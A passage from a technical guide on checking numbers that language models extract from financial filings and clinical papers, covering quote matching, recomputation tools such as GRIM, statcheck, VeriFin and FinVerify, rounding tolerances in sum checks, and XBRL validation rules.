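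That result is weak evidence about financial tables. Only Wang rated the sample, and only about 15% of all records are whole numbers or numerical ranges. An entry of one or two thousand characters about a single species also contains few similar figures to confuse.

Zhang and colleagues found much less support. They asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and required a quote for each claim in the answers. Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Across the models, quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims that had at least one genuine quote. A language model made these judgements, which closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of 70.

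Most of the other claims had partial support. For example, GLM-5.2 recommended atorvastatin at 40–80 mg with a quote that included the drug's name but not the dose. Claude Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin in the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quote contained only the dose. The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the text the model had read. When another model searched that text for it, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%.

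The two results are easier to reconcile if we count the facts each quote has to support. A trait record contains one value about a known species, while a clinical claim can combine a drug, a dose, a group of patients and a starting date. An extracted figure falls in between. Checking that the number is in the quote would catch the missing atorvastatin dose, but it isn't enough for "revenue was 48,210 thousand dollars in 2025", which also contains a period and a unit that the revenue row doesn't support.

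Wu and colleagues found the same problem in records of satellite vibration tests. The model Qwen-plus entered 65 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, as the level at which a test must be aborted. The quote it gave contained 65 g, but as the limit for a different purpose. A general quote check accepted the value. Only an added rule, which required the quote to mention aborting the test, rejected it.

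Strict rules also reject some correct values. After Wu and colleagues added such rules for individual fields, the quote checks removed 61 values, 53 of which were correct. The models had made few mistakes, and many of their correct values came with shortened or incomplete quotes.

Some false rejects occur because the searched text differs from the text the model received, not because the model made an error. When Wang searched the stored texts for 5.4 million quotes, about 10% were not found, although the extraction software had found them earlier. Many of these had come from a separate part of the database. Others contained quotation marks, which the search software had stored with an extra backslash. A quote that runs over a page break can also fail to match. The search should therefore use exactly the text that the model received.

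### Quoting the column heading and the units

In most of the false accepts in Filing-Evidence, the figure came from the right line, so Nandula proposes also requiring quotes of the column heading and the statement of units. Code would then check how both relate to the figure.

Suppose a model takes the 2024 column of the income table for 2025. It returns 44,350 as revenue for 2025 and quotes the complete revenue row. The two versions of the check give different results:

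| Test | Row quote only | Row, heading and units |
|---|---|---|
| The row quote is on the page | pass | pass |
| 44,350 is in the row quote | pass | pass |
| The heading above 44,350 is 2025 | not tested | fail (it is 2024) |
| The table states its units | not tested | pass |
| Outcome | accepted | rejected |

Code has to find the column that contains 44,350 and read the heading above it. A heading quoted by the model is not enough, because a model that has confused the columns may well quote "2025", which also appears in the table. Finding the right heading is easier if the software has kept the table's structure. For this reason, *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark on financial documents, stores each number with its row label, column label, unit and period.

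Code can use the statement of units to apply the scale. If the model returns 48,210 and quotes "in thousands of dollars", code can enter 48,210,000 even if the model has left the scale out. The quoted statement must be the one that governs the table, which can be far from the figure. In the document that *Beyond Top-K* analysed, it was a median of 13 lines above the figure, and up to 143. Some tables used lakh (100,000 rupees) and others crore (10 million), so a genuine quote from a neighbouring table could make a figure wrong by a factor of 100. If no statement applies, the check should abstain.

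Errors of scale, unit, column and period made up 87% of the false accepts in the plain setup, so the stronger check could in principle remove most of them. Nandula has not tested it. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because headings can span several columns or rows, and the code will read the wrong heading if the conversion to text has shifted a column.

The benefit is also likely to be smaller for the strongest models, whose binding errors in *NumTrace* mostly involved matching a number to the wrong concept. For example, Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within one year has the same heading and units as its current debt. Only the row label differs, and code cannot easily check whether that label matches the requested concept.

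### Checking figures at the moment of display

A language model can misstate a number when writing a report, even if the value in the database is correct. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal, moves the check to the point where the figure appears on the screen.

The database stores each figure with an identifier, indicator, entity, period, value and unit. When the model writes a number, it adds a tag with the identifier. The display software looks up the record and compares its value with the model's number. If they match, it shows the number with a mark, and if they don't, it shows a warning. A number without a tag gets no mark, even if it is correct. Only the display software can add the mark, so the model cannot fake it by writing a tick.

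A stated policy determines what counts as a match. It can require equality, or allow rounding, different ways of writing the scale, or a tolerance for numbers qualified by a word such as "about". For example, the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024, so "6%" counts as a match under a policy that allows rounding to whole numbers.

The rounding rule is loose because it rounds both numbers before comparing them, so a displayed 6.4% would also match 5.7%. A tolerance based on how precisely each number is printed would accept 6% as a match for 5.7% but reject 6.4%.

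The mark guarantees only that the number matches the record in its tag. If the database lists 44,350 as revenue for 2025, the software will mark that figure as verified even if that entry is wrong. The model can also tag a number in a sentence about 2025 with the record for 2024. The number would still match its record, and a reader would notice the mistake only by looking at the record's details. Proof-Carrying Numbers protects figures after extraction and depends on other checks to get them into the database correctly.

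### Missed values have no quote

None of these methods can reveal a value the model missed. If the model returns "not found" for gross profit in 2024, there is no quote to search for and no position to inspect. In Wang's project, the model left 37% of 10.8 million possible fields empty, and the quote check could not show how many of the missing values were in the text.

Incomplete lists cause the same difficulty. In one test, Wu and colleagues removed one of the three directions in which a satellite part had been shaken. The quote check accepted the shortened list because everything still on it was in the records. LangExtract can split a document into smaller sections and search it several times to find more items, but a pass that finds nothing new does not prove the list is complete.

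## Recomputing figures from their inputs

A quote check confirms that a number appears in the source. If a company or research team calculated the number from others in the same document, code can also repeat the calculation. Such numbers include growth rates, ratios, percentages, standard errors and p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the reported one if the treatment had no effect.

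The two example sources allow three such checks:

| Extracted figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth, 8.7% | 48,210 / 44,350 − 1 | 0.0870 |
| Event rate, 19.5% | 23 / 118 | 0.1949 |
| Standard error, 1.5 | 12.0 / √64 | 1.5 |

Because documents round their results, a match confirms some inputs more precisely than others. With 118 patients, 22 events would give 18.6% and 24 would give 20.3%, so only 23 matches the reported percentage. Revenue is less tightly constrained, since any 2025 figure from 48,187 to 48,230 gives growth of 8.7%. The check therefore catches the miscopied 48,120, which gives 8.5%, but would miss a miscopied 48,201. It also cannot detect that the model left out "in thousands" for both years, because the scale cancels in a ratio.

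### Repeating the model's own calculation

Suppose a model calculates the growth rate itself but divides the increase, 3,860, by the revenue for 2025 instead of 2024, and so reports 8.0%. A checker that repeats the calculation also gets 8.0% and accepts the error. Repeating a calculation catches only internal inconsistencies, and few errors are of that kind. Of the 190 wrong answers that Guan and colleagues classified, two involved arithmetic, a sign or an accounting identity. An independent check takes the formula, (new − old) / old, from a source other than the answer and fetches both revenues from the table.

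In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model put Texas Instruments' total current assets for fiscal 2025 at $8,946 million. Four items in the filing add up to exactly that (3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102), all for the right period and in the right unit. But the company's definition of the total also includes inventory of 4,804, which brings it to 13,750. Neither checking the quotes nor redoing the sum would have revealed the omission.

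Some systems are only partly independent of the claims they check. *FinGround* (2026), which checks financial answers written by language models, chooses the formula that a claim implies from 47 templates and then fetches the inputs from table cells. A claim based on the wrong formula could therefore lead it to choose that same formula. *FinGround* also accepts differences of up to 0.5%, so it would pass a gross profit of 18,061 instead of 18,070, which results from using 48,201 as revenue.

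In *LAVA* (2026), a system for auditing financial documents, a model writes a formula for each audit rule and Python runs it. A second model compares the formula with the rule and can send it back for rewriting. Running the formula in Python prevents arithmetic errors, but both models could misread the rule in the same way. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* leaves less to the model, which only chooses among eleven kinds of check, such as a ratio or a difference. Each kind has a fixed function that does the arithmetic.

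### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Medical researchers also use recomputation to fill gaps. A meta-analysis of average scores needs each arm's standard deviation, but many papers give only a standard error or a confidence interval, a range that expresses how precisely the trial has measured the mean. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews, gives the conversions:

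standard deviation = standard error × √n

standard error = (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.92

The second formula is for a 95% interval in a large sample. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, so it is 3.92 standard errors wide. For a 90% interval the divisor is 3.29, and for a 99% interval it is 5.15.

Small samples need a larger divisor, taken from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. In Cochrane's example, an arm with 25 patients has an interval from 30.0 to 34.2. The right divisor is 4.128, which gives a standard deviation of 5.09. Using 3.92 would give 5.36, about 5% too high. Cochrane recommends the t distribution below about 60 patients per arm and warns that papers with 60 to 100 may have used either method.

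The example trial, with 64 patients, falls in that range. Suppose it reports a mean symptom score of 21.34 and a 95% interval from 18.3 to 24.3. The standard error is then 1.53 with the large-sample divisor and 1.50 with the t distribution. Both round to the printed 1.5, so the check gives the same result whichever method the researchers used.

The interval must describe a single arm. Papers often print an interval for the difference between two arms, and using that interval in these formulas gives a wrong standard deviation. The interval should also be symmetrical around the mean. If it isn't, the researchers may have calculated it on a logarithmic scale, as in a vaccine trial that Cochrane cites, where the average antibody level was 24 and the interval was 17 to 34.

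Cochrane calls it "particularly misleading" to mistake a standard error for a standard deviation, and recomputation can catch this mistake. If a model enters 1.5 as the standard deviation for a sample of 64, code calculates a standard error of 1.5 / √64 = 0.1875, but the standard error calculated from the confidence interval is 1.5. The two differ by a factor of 8, which is √n, indicating that the model entered the standard error as the standard deviation.

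If uncorrected, the error gives the result 64 times its proper weight in a meta-analysis that uses inverse-variance weighting (1 / 0.1875² = 28.44 instead of 1 / 1.5² = 0.444). The factor always equals n, so the error distorts the weight more in larger trials. If one of ten equally precise results had this error, it would contribute 88% (64/73) of the pooled average instead of 10%. In a comparison of two arms, the full factor applies only if both arms have the error. If only one of two similar arms has it, the weight roughly doubles. Methods that allow for real differences between trials also reduce the effect, because they add the same amount to every result's variance.

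### Impossible averages

The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published in 2016, can find an error in a mean even when the document gives no inputs except the number of people. It checks whether that many whole-number answers could have produced the printed mean. The sum of the answers must be a whole number, so only certain means are possible.

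If every patient's symptom score is a whole number, the sum of the scores must be too. A mean of 21.34 among 64 patients implies a sum of about 1,365.8. The nearest whole number, 1,366, gives 1,366 / 64 = 21.344, which rounds to 21.34, so the mean is possible. If the model had miscopied the mean as 21.35, the test would fail, because a sum of 1,366 gives 21.34 and 1,367 gives 21.36. The test can also expose a wrong n. If the model had taken n = 60 from another arm, 21.34 would fail because the nearest possible means would be 21.33 and 21.35.

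GRIM misses many errors. With 64 patients, only 64 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a random error in the decimals has roughly a 64% chance of passing. With 100 or more patients, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test detects nothing. A percentage with one decimal place is equivalent to a fraction with three, so GRIM can check percentages for samples of up to about 1,000 people. For example, 19.5% is possible with 118 patients but not with the 104 who completed treatment, because 20 events would give 19.2% and 21 would give 20.2%.

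False alarms arise when the data are not single whole numbers. If each patient's score is the average of five questions, the effective sample size is 64 × 5 = 320, and means that looked impossible become possible. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) recounts that Brown and Heathers once made this mistake. False alarms can also arise when a few patients skipped the question and the table doesn't show the smaller n.

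Pleunes tried to automate GRIM by having GPT-4o-mini extract the means and sample sizes. The script found few of the real inconsistencies. The mean, the sample size and the type of data were often in different parts of the paper, and the model was poor at identifying which means the test applied to. The arithmetic takes one line of code, but matching each input to what it describes is as hard as it is for any other extracted value.

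### Checking p-values with statcheck

Code can recalculate a p-value from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, a number that usually depends on the sample size. The free program statcheck does this for psychology papers. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe four steps:

1. The program converts the article to plain text.
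2. It searches for results in the format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05".
3. It recalculates the p-value, assuming a two-tailed test, which looks for an effect in either direction.
4. It compares the two p-values and allows for rounding.

In the example in step 2, the printed t of 2.0 could be rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, so the p-value could be anywhere from 0.0498 to 0.0613. Part of that range is below 0.05, so the program accepts the reported "p < .05", even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = 0.055.

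Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on eight psychology journals. Of the 16,695 articles with results it could read, about half contained at least one mismatch, and one in eight had a mismatch that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Running such a test on extracted data will therefore turn up many errors that were already in the papers and that the model copied correctly. A mismatch also doesn't show which number is wrong. *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the program's manual, points out that the error may be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom instead of the p-value. The first step after a mismatch should be to compare all the extracted numbers with the paper.

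Other mismatches are false alarms. A one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, normally halves the p-value. Researchers who run many tests sometimes multiply their p-values to compensate, and statcheck does not recognise this. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) found that the program correctly passed at least 96% of consistent results. Consistent results are far more common than errors, however, so the few that are wrongly flagged can still make up a large share of all flags. In Pleunes's breakdown, the default settings flagged 60 of 685 results, and 26 of those flags were false alarms by the original coders' standard. Eleven involved a statistical correction, eight were one-tailed tests, and seven were values printed as "p = .000", which is arguably an error because a p-value cannot be exactly zero.

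An optional setting accepts a one-tailed value if a term such as "one-tailed" appears anywhere in the article. It removed seven of the eight false alarms from one-tailed tests but let five real errors through.

In the same test, the program read only 61% of the results that people had found by hand, mostly because papers put results in tables or placed another number before the p-value. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, shows that it can overlook a result just because a semicolon replaces a comma. When Böschen gave it 52 made-up results, each labelled with a different letter, it treated 43 of them as chi-square tests, a common test for counts. It also mistakes R², a measure of how well a statistical model fits, for a chi-square test. Böschen advises against using the program at all, but the validity study supports it as a first filter for papers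 in the expected format.

Pleunes had GPT-4o-mini extract the statistics and used Python for the calculations. The script found 805 of 869 results, after Pleunes had excluded eight articles whose tables were missing from the files. Under stricter scoring, it raised four false alarms. In three of them, the model had copied the wrong comparison sign, for example ">" instead of "<", so the alarms were wrong about the paper but did reveal errors in the extraction.

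The script missed one inconsistency because Python had converted "4.00" to 4.0. The script then treated the figure as rounded to one decimal place instead of two, and allowed too wide a range. A system that recomputes figures should store each number as printed, including trailing zeros.

### How VeriFin checks a calculated figure

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, apply independent recomputation to company filings. One of their questions asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025, with the total removed from the table that the answering model sees. VeriFin checks the answer in five steps:

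1. A language model reads the question and the filing, and proposes which inputs, periods, units and formula the check needs.
2. Code finds each input among the company's XBRL facts. The concept, period and unit must all match. If the model extracted a different value, the filed one normally replaces it. For Apple, the inputs are research and development (34,550) and selling, general and administrative costs (27,601), in millions of dollars.
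3. Code looks for an authoritative formula. It first tries a calculation stated in the question, then the calculation linkbase, a part of the XBRL filing in which the company declares which items make up each subtotal. After that come a registry of standard definitions and any definition in the filing's text.
4. The software passes the inputs, the formula and the answer to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities can all hold together.
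5. VeriFin accepts the answer if they can and rejects it if they cannot. If it could not establish an input or a formula, it abstains.

For the Apple question, the solver receives these conditions:

x₁ = 34,550

x₂ = 27,601

y = x₁ + x₂

|y − answer| ≤ 0.5

The tolerance is half a unit in the last printed digit, here half a million dollars. The correct answer, 62,151, satisfies all four conditions. The total for 2024, 57,467, fails the last one, so VeriFin would reject the answer if a model had taken it from the wrong column.

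Once every input has a fixed value, ordinary arithmetic gives the same result as Z3. Z3 can also identify which conditions conflict, but this does not always help. For Texas Instruments, the conflicting set contained all seven conditions, and the clue to the missing inventory was the gap of 4,804.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong. The evidence is strongest for XBRLFiling, their own set of 600 questions about 28 US companies, but that set also suits the method best because its questions come from the same filed calculation relations that VeriFin uses as formulas. On the 67 questions from another set, FinanceBench, VeriFin accepted only ten answers from Qwen2.5-7B. All ten were correct, but with so few, the true share of accepted answers that are correct could be as low as 69%.

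VeriFin also rejected many correct answers. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 XBRLFiling questions correctly, and VeriFin rejected its three wrong answers along with 37 correct ones. Of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers, it rejected 73 and accepted 35. Some of these false rejections were binding errors by VeriFin. It compared one correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts for fiscal 2026, and in another case confused the net value of property and equipment with the gross value. When the answering model is as accurate as GPT-5.5 was here, most rejections will be false, and people will spend their time clearing correct values.

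### FinVerify and the model judge

FinVerify, the system by Guan and colleagues, uses the same method and adds further checks. A language model first collects the inputs, each with a quote, and code discards any quote that is not in the evidence. Fixed rules then decide which of five checks apply:

- Was the source public by the date in the question?
- Does the evidence contain the numbers?
- Do the inputs match in period, unit, entity and accounting basis?
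- Is the arithmetic right, and does it agree with the relations the company filed?
- Is this the right formula for the requested measure?

FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every check that applies. It rejects an answer when a check proves a violation and abstains when evidence is missing, because a missing source does not prove a number wrong. On XBRLFiling, it recalculated the figures directly, without Z3.

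Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a model judge on five sets of answers. Both systems used Claude Haiku 4.5 as their language model. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct.

| | Agent answers | FinanceBench | XBRLFiling | FinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers (wrong or missing) | 357 (190) | 67 (22) | 600 (99) | 600 (117) | 600 (59) |
| Precision with no check | 46.8% | 67.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 90.9% |
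| Precision, judge | 56.4% | 69.7% | 98.4% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| Precision, FinVerify | 76.7% | 87.9% | 99.8% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted, judge | 120 | 10 | 4 | 26 | 15 |
| Wrong answers accepted, FinVerify | 21 | 4 | 1 | 49 | 43 |
| Correct answers rejected, judge | 12 | 22 | 247 | 333 | 338 |
| Correct answers rejected, FinVerify | 65 | 6 | 17 | 46 | 13 |
| Abstentions, judge | 1 | 0 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
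| Abstentions, FinVerify | 67 | 17 | 4 | 83 | 39 |

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where companies had filed a usable relation for 591 of the 600 answers. It rejected 94 wrong answers and accepted one. It also rejected 17 correct answers. VeriFin had rejected 46 correct answers from the same set, but Guan and colleagues did not set out to compare the two systems.

The agent answers were long analyses with several parts. FinVerify accepted far fewer wrong answers than the judge did, but it also accepted only 69 of the 167 correct ones, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33. The judge accepted 155 of the correct answers. Guan and colleagues designed the five checks after studying the wrong answers in this set, so the result on new answers could be worse.

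FinQA and TAT-QA supply only a passage and a table, with no filed facts or relations. Of the wrong answers that contained a number, FinVerify accepted 49 of 93 on FinQA and 43 of 54 on TAT-QA. Its precision looks high mainly because most answers were correct. The judge accepted fewer wrong answers on both sets but rejected more than 60% of the correct ones. Neither would be much use as the only check on figures from a document without XBRL tags.

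FinVerify also had an advantage on the other three sets, because the judge was given less evidence. FinVerify had access to the filing tables behind the agents' answers and to the full filings for FinanceBench and XBRLFiling, while the judge had only the agents' records or excerpts, and used a single fixed prompt. A judge with the same filings might have done better. The differences were small on FinQA and TAT-QA, where both had the same evidence, which suggests that access to filed data explains much of FinVerify's lead.

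FinVerify accepted four answers on FinanceBench that were scored as wrong, but some of them may be correct. One was 20.0 where the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion", and another was −3.0 for a fall from 24.6% to 21.6%.

### Wrong definitions, wrong inputs and figures without a formula

Recomputation cannot establish what a question means. In the Caterpillar example, 19.1% and 17.5% are both correct divisions, and the right answer depends on the intended definition of the ratio. A registry fixes one definition in advance, which may not be the one the user intends. FinVerify gives priority to a definition in the question itself, so a user who needs a particular ratio should define it there.

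Some definitions exist only in the document, such as the debt limits in a loan agreement. For these, *FormaFin* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter model to turn each clause into a formula. Code then compares the formula's result with other models' answers. The formulas caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of wrong answers, depending on which model had answered, and wrongly flagged about 5% of correct ones. When the formulas from two models provably agreed, which happened for 92% of clauses, the rate of false flags fell to 0.8% or less. The approach is promising for contracts, but a model still writes the formula, and two models can misread a clause in the same way.

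Recomputation also passes a figure when its inputs are all wrong in the same way. For example, the per-protocol rate of 20.2% is the correct result of dividing 21 by 104, but the review needed 23 of 118. Agand treats correct code running on wrongly extracted inputs as a typical error of financial systems. Fetching the inputs again from XBRL facts reduces the risk for company filings, but trial reports have no XBRL tags.

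Many extracted values, such as revenue, the number of patients in a trial arm and the size of a tumour, are counts or measurements with no formula. Recomputation can test them only indirectly, when the document also reports a figure that depends on them, as the 8.7% depends on revenue. A patient's notes usually contain no figure that depends on a single PSA level, so recomputation can't check it.

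## Checking fields against one another

A company's revenue minus its cost of sales should equal its gross profit, so code can check each of these numbers against the other two. This check can also reveal a missing value, which a quote check cannot. If a model drops one row from a table of expenses, the remaining rows no longer add up to the printed total.

### Relations that code can test

| Relation | Example |
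|---|---|
| Parts and total | The items on an invoice add up to the subtotal |
| Accounting identity | Assets equal liabilities plus equity |
| Same figure in two places | Net income is the same in the income statement and the cash flow statement |
| Opening and closing balance | Opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals equals closing balance |
| Patients in a trial | The arms add up to the number randomised |
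| Upper limit | An arm has no more patients with an event than patients |

A few lines of code can check each relation. In *FinRule-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on financial tables, every accounting rule is a function that returns true only if a table satisfies the rule. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes similar checks for invoices, including one that the invoice date comes before the due date. The system in *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) reads investment statements. Code compares the value of each holding with its quantity times its price, and a person then compares the sum of the holdings in each account with the printed total.

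Checking balances against the movements between them can expose a figure taken from the wrong date. In Smink's example, a model gave the 2014 opening balance of $1,701 million as the closing balance, which was $1,171 million. The year's movements must have totaled −$530 million, so adding them to the opening balance would have revealed the mistake.

In a trial, the numbers of patients randomised to each arm should add up to the total randomised. Suppose the example trial randomised 239 patients, 118 to one arm and 121 to the other. If a model enters 104 for the first arm, the number who completed treatment, the arms add up to only 225 and the check fails. This rule doesn't suit the numbers analysed, which are often lower than the numbers randomised. In the SELECT2 stroke trial, the correct death counts covered 177 and 171 patients, a total of 348. A model wrongly extracted hospital deaths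 instead, which covered 178 and 174 patients, a total of 352. If 352 is the number randomised, a strict rule would reject the correct counts and accept the wrong ones. For patients analysed, the rule should only require that the total not exceed the number randomised.

If only one figure is needed, there may be nothing to compare it with. For example, a model gave Exxon Mobil's current debt as 4,892 instead of 4,955. The company's current liabilities would then have added up to 63 less than their stated total, but checking this would have required the model to extract the total and every other item in it. It can be worth extracting these extra figures just for the check.

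### How much rounding to allow

Rounded figures can be correct without adding up exactly. In an example from XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022), a balance sheet lists debtors of €12.1 million and cash of €45.4 million, which add up to €57.5 million, but gives the total as €57.6 million. The exact amounts are €12,141,123 and €45,441,321, which add up to €57,582,444, so all three printed figures are rounded correctly.

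Let u be one unit of the last printed digit, here €0.1 million, and suppose that k rounded items add up to a rounded total. Rounding moves each item by at most u/2, so it moves their sum by at most k × u/2. It also moves the printed total by at most u/2. In the worst case these errors all widen the gap, so the largest gap that rounding can explain is

k × u/2 + u/2 = (k + 1)/2 × u

With two items, the tolerance is 1.5 units. Since the printed figures are whole numbers of units, a gap of one unit passes and a gap of two fails. The same tolerance applies when the relation subtracts an item, because rounding can still move that item up or down.

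The tolerance becomes loose in long tables. It is 10.5 units for 20 items, but rounding errors mostly cancel out. If the errors are independent and evenly spread, the gap has a standard deviation of √((k + 1)/12) units, or about 1.3 for 20 items. Rounding alone would then produce a gap of five units or more in fewer than one such table in a thousand. A checker could therefore reject gaps above the tolerance and send smaller gaps to a person if they exceed about three standard deviations.

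When figures have different precision, code can work with ranges. XBRL International (2022) specifies a method that treats 5,000, rounded to the nearest thousand, as anything from 4,500 to 5,500. To check a sum, software adds up the lower ends of the items' ranges and then the upper ends, and accepts the sum if the resulting range overlaps the total's range. If the document also gives the same figure as 5,500, rounded to the nearest hundred, the software uses only the overlap of the two ranges, from 5,450 to 5,500.

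Some companies cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, so the check needs a different range. If the figures are positive, the sum of k printed items can be up to k − 1 units below the printed total but never above it.

### Locating the wrong number

Suppose a model miscopies revenue in the income table as 48,120. Revenue minus cost of sales is then 48,120 − 30,140 = 17,980, which is 90 less than the gross profit of 18,070. This difference exceeds the tolerance of 1.5, so the check fails. The check would also catch a misreading of 48,201, an error too small to detect from the rounded growth rate of 8.7%. It would miss 48,211, because the difference of 1 is within the tolerance.

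The gap alone does not show which of the three figures is wrong, but 90 is a multiple of 9, which suggests swapped digits. Revenue is the only figure in which swapping two digits closes the gap, and changing a single digit in any of the three figures would not. This is a good reason to check revenue first, but code should not correct it automatically.

Other gaps also suggest a cause:

| Gap between the sum and the total | Possible cause |
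|---|---|
| A multiple of 9 | Two swapped digits |
| One digit followed by zeros, such as 100 | One misread digit |
| Equal to one item | An item missing or counted twice |
| Twice one item | An item with the wrong sign |
| 99.9% of one item | An item 1,000 times too large |

XBRL US, the organisation that promotes XBRL in the United States, publishes rules for checking filings. In an example from its *Financial Statement Tables Calculation Check of Required Context* (2021), a company reported an operating loss of $89,202,000, but the components give a loss of $89,341,000. The $139,000 difference equals the cost of revenue, which the company had probably already included in its operating expenses.

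A table with both row and column totals can identify a wrong cell directly. Suppose the report splits the 2025 revenue by region and half-year:

| | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 12,400 | 13,150 | 25,550 |
| Asia | 10,930 | 11,730 | 22,660 |
| Total | 23,330 | 24,880 | 48,210 |

If a model enters 11,370 for Asia in the second half, the Asia row and the second-half column both fall 360 short of their totals. If only one cell is wrong, it must be the one where they cross, and adding 360 gives the correct 11,730. If the model swaps Asia's two half-years, the row still adds up, but the columns are off by 800 in opposite directions. Two errors in different rows and columns are harder to locate. Matching the gaps by size shows which row goes with which column, unless the errors are the same size, which leaves four possible cells.

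### Errors that leave the sums intact

A sum check misses some errors, which can be identified with a little algebra. If x is the vector of extracted values, the relations between them can be written as Ax = 0, where each row of A holds the coefficients of one relation. For the income table, x = (revenue, cost of sales, gross profit) and A = (1, −1, −1), so Ax is revenue minus cost of sales minus gross profit.

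If every value is wrong by the same factor c, then

A(cx) = c(Ax) = c × 0 = 0

If a model fails to apply the note "in thousands of dollars", every value is 1,000 times too small, but the relation between the values still holds. No check of a relation of this form can reveal the error.

More generally, if the extracted values are x + e, where e contains the errors, the check calculates A(x + e) = Ae. It passes whenever Ae is zero or within the tolerance. These cases all pass, with every amount in thousands of dollars:

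| Error | Revenue | Cost of sales | Gross profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale left out everywhere | 48.21 | 30.14 | 18.07 | 0 |
| All values from 2024 | 44,350 | 28,060 | 16,290 | 0 |
| Cost of sales and gross profit swapped | 48,210 | 18,070 | 30,140 | 0 |
| Two errors that cancel | 48,120 | 30,140 | 17,980 | 0 |
| Zeros instead of "not found" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking fields against one another rarely misses two independent errors, because they seldom cancel out. It is more likely to miss a single mistake that changes several values consistently, such as reading the wrong column. It can miss swapped trial arms for the same reason. In the meta-analysis of home telemonitoring, its human authors had swapped two event counts, but the total number of events remained correct.

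Catching these errors takes information from outside the relation. To detect a wrong year, code can compare the new record with the previous year's. If all three values for 2025 equal those in the 2024 record, the model has probably read the 2024 column. A limit in fixed units can help detect a wrong scale.

### Limits and scale rules

XBRL US has a Data Quality Committee that writes such limits for company filings, along with many other tests. XBRL US's *Approved Validation Rules* lists 196 rules as of June 2026. The committee also works with the SEC to build its rules for US accounting standards into the SEC's own checks, as Pryde explains in *XBRL US Data Quality Committee*. The rules are meant for companies preparing their filings, but several would also catch extraction errors:

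| Rule | Extraction error it could catch |
|---|---|
| Certain items cannot be negative | Wrong sign |
| Shorter periods add up to the longer one | Figure from the wrong period |
| An amount that can only grow is no larger for a shorter period | Figure from the wrong period |
| A percentage is at most 10, meaning 1,000% | Percentage not converted to a fraction |
| Two counts of a company's shares differ by a factor of at most 100 | Wrong scale in one place |
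| A larger company has at least one balance-sheet value above $1 million | Scale left out everywhere |

The last rule, from XBRL US's *Balance Sheet Numerical Scaling* (2024), addresses the scale error that sums cannot detect. It flags a balance sheet if its largest value is below a set minimum. In the document's example, that value is total assets of $123,000, which is implausible for a company of that class. The minimum has to be low enough to avoid false alarms, so the rule misses the same error at bigger companies. If a model left out "in thousands", assets of $2 billion would become $2 million and still pass. A tighter check, such as flagging any value above ten times or below a tenth of last year's, would catch this.

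The percentage rule has a similar weakness. XBRL stores percentages as fractions, so the trial's event rate of 19.5% should be entered as 0.195. The rule catches an entry of 19.5 but misses revenue growth of 8.7% entered as 8.7.

Range checks work well for values that vary little, but medical measurements often vary a lot. For example, a range wide enough for real patients would miss the tenfold error of extracting a PSA level of 4.5 as 45, because both levels occur in patients with prostate cancer.

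### The Karnataka budget

Cross-field checks are especially useful when nobody has a correct version of the data. Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the 2020–21 finances of the Indian state of Karnataka from seven PDF volumes totalling 1,054 pages. The documents divide spending into several levels of headings and print a total at each level. The model read each page as an image, along with the data it had extracted from the previous page, so it could follow tables across pages.

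Code then ran two kinds of check. One added up the lowest-level items and compared the sum with the total printed above them. The other compared totals printed in two different tables.

| Check | Passed | Run | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items add up to their total | 1,304 | 1,634 | 80% |
| Same total in two tables | 648 | 677 | 96% |
| Both | 1,952 | 2,311 | 84% |

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the structure of the headings in different tables, which can reveal lost or misplaced rows even when the numbers are right. The structures were identical in 74% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the volume.

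The software recorded the page and row of every failure. One was on page 3 of the first volume, in the row "Total 09". The sums matched for the 2018–19 accounts and the 2020–21 budget, but not for the original and revised 2019–20 budgets, so a reviewer had to look at only two columns of one table.

The share of extracted numbers that were right could well be higher than 84%, because a single wrong number makes a whole check fail. In the "Total 09" example, one check covers four columns. Suppose each check involves 20 numbers and errors are independent. If 98.9% of the numbers are right, only about 80% of the checks will pass (0.989²⁰ = 0.80).

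The pass rate could also overstate accuracy. The checks miss swapped items and errors in numbers that aren't part of any sum, and a match between two totals doesn't show that the items beneath them are correct. A check can also fail when every number was copied correctly, because the document itself contains an error or the software misclassified a row. To measure accuracy, someone would have to compare a random sample of the extracted numbers with the original pages.

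### Matching the same figure across tables

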